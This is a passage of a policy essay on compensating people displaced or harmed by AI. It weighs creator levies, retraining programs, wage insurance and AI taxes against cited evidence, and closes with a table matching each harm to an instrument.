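Suppose a license of this kind charged 1% on $100 billion of annual revenue and divided the $1 billion equally among 10 million works. Ruth would get $100 for each of her ten novels, or $1,000 a year, compared with the $5,800 a year she loses to AI-written books. If the money were divided in proportion to sales instead, famous authors would get most of it, although Judge Chhabria expected dilution to hurt them least. Either way, the license wouldn't help a new novelist whose book no developer had copied.

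The legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy in 2023 that could help her. AI companies would pay the levy because their products compete with human work, whether or not they had copied anyone in particular. The money would go to social and cultural funds for creators. This would cover dilution more completely than copyright does. But the people running the funds would have to choose whom to support, and established authors would probably have more influence over them than beginners would.

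Levies also go out of date. In 1992 Congress put a royalty of 2% on digital music recorders and 3% on blank discs and tapes, to compensate the music industry for home copying. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a portable MP3 player didn't count as a recorder under the law, partly because it copied music from a computer, which the law didn't cover either. People soon did most of their copying on devices exempt from the royalty. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could fail in the same way if AI companies started to earn their money from advertising.

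Canada tried something similar for news. Under a 2023 law, Google agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so publishers lost readers as well as the payments they had hoped for. An AI company that can manage without a country's news might also stop using it rather than pay.

### Retraining and wage insurance

The United States has decades of experience helping workers who lose jobs to lawful competition. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, offered retraining and extra months of income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. A group of workers applied to the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had caused the job losses. The program stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

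In a 2012 evaluation, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people who had lost their jobs and claimed unemployment benefits. Participants still earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group four years later, and the program's costs to society exceeded its benefits by about $54,000 per participant. Participants had spent months in training while others were working, and many didn't find jobs in the occupations they had trained for.

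In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favorable conclusion. He found that workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether a group got help depended partly on luck. That probably makes his study better evidence of cause and effect than the Mathematica study, in which workers had chosen to take part and may have had worse prospects to begin with.

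Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people who needed it. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that where Chinese imports hit local industries hardest, spending on disability benefits rose more than 30 times as much as spending on the program. A similar program for AI would require officials to find out why each job disappeared. Employers left the automation box on New York's layoff form blank, which suggests that this would be at least as hard for AI as for trade.

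Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance included it for workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job. It covered half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A translator whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would reach that limit. Covering all 100 translators would cost $1 million over two years, while their former customers saved $4.9 million every year.

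In a 2024 study, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit for wage insurance. Those eligible found work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The program may have paid for itself, because people with jobs pay taxes and don't claim unemployment benefits. But in a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, offering displaced workers 75% of their lost pay raised the share who found full-time work within six months by only about four percentage points.

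Under a general wage insurance scheme, nobody would have to establish whether a worker lost a job because of AI, trade or a bad manager, which is the hardest part of investigating a claim. But paying $5,000 each to four million Americans a year would cost $20 billion annually. The scheme also wouldn't help people who can't find any job, or graduates who have never been hired and so have no earlier wage to insure.

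### Taxes on AI

A tax on AI could help pay for these programs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government. On $200 billion of revenue, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, less than a third of the cost of the wage insurance in the example.

A tax on AI use would raise prices for everyone, including students who use tutoring programs and hospitals that use software to find tumors. A tax on profits affects prices less but raises little from companies that invest more than they earn. Either tax could slow innovation or encourage companies to move abroad.

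Economists have mostly recommended low rates. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated in 2023 that the best tax on industrial robots, allowing for their effect on inequality, was between 1% and 3.7%. But they relied on data about factory robots, which have replaced a much narrower range of work than AI might. In an earlier study, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at only about 5%. An employer may therefore save money by replacing a worker with software that does the job slightly worse. Taxing labor and software more equally would reduce that advantage without requiring anyone to define AI.

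### Which instrument suits which harm

| Harm | Most suitable instrument | Who would still be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that are hard to trace to a chatbot | No-fault fund | People whose injury isn't on the fund's list |
| Exposure to catastrophe, now or in future generations | Safety rules and incident reports | The victims, if the rules fail |
| Creators' lost sales | Levy on AI companies | Creators whom the fund's managers don't choose |
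| Lower pay after losing a job | Wage insurance | People who were never hired |
| Loss of skill | Rules for schools and employers | Adults who chose the software themselves |
| Less reliable shared information | Rules on systemic risk, or public money for news and reference works | Readers misled in the meantime |
| Loss of influence | None | Nearly everyone affected |

Young people who were never hired could benefit from a subsidy to employers who take on beginners. Like wage insurance, the subsidy wouldn't require proof that AI was responsible, but it would pay for some jobs that employers would have offered anyway. Daniel, the pharmacist, could claim wage insurance only if it covered self-employed people, and only after he found a lower-paid job.

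Public funding for news is risky because the government can threaten to withdraw it. A fund with independent managers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it if politicians still set the budget.

Taxes on AI could make the loss of influence worse. They would replace some of the money people lose, but not the bargaining power people have when employers and governments need their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to oil states, and a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would resemble one. It might hesitate to regulate those companies strictly, because any limit on their growth would also reduce the money available for the people they had displaced.
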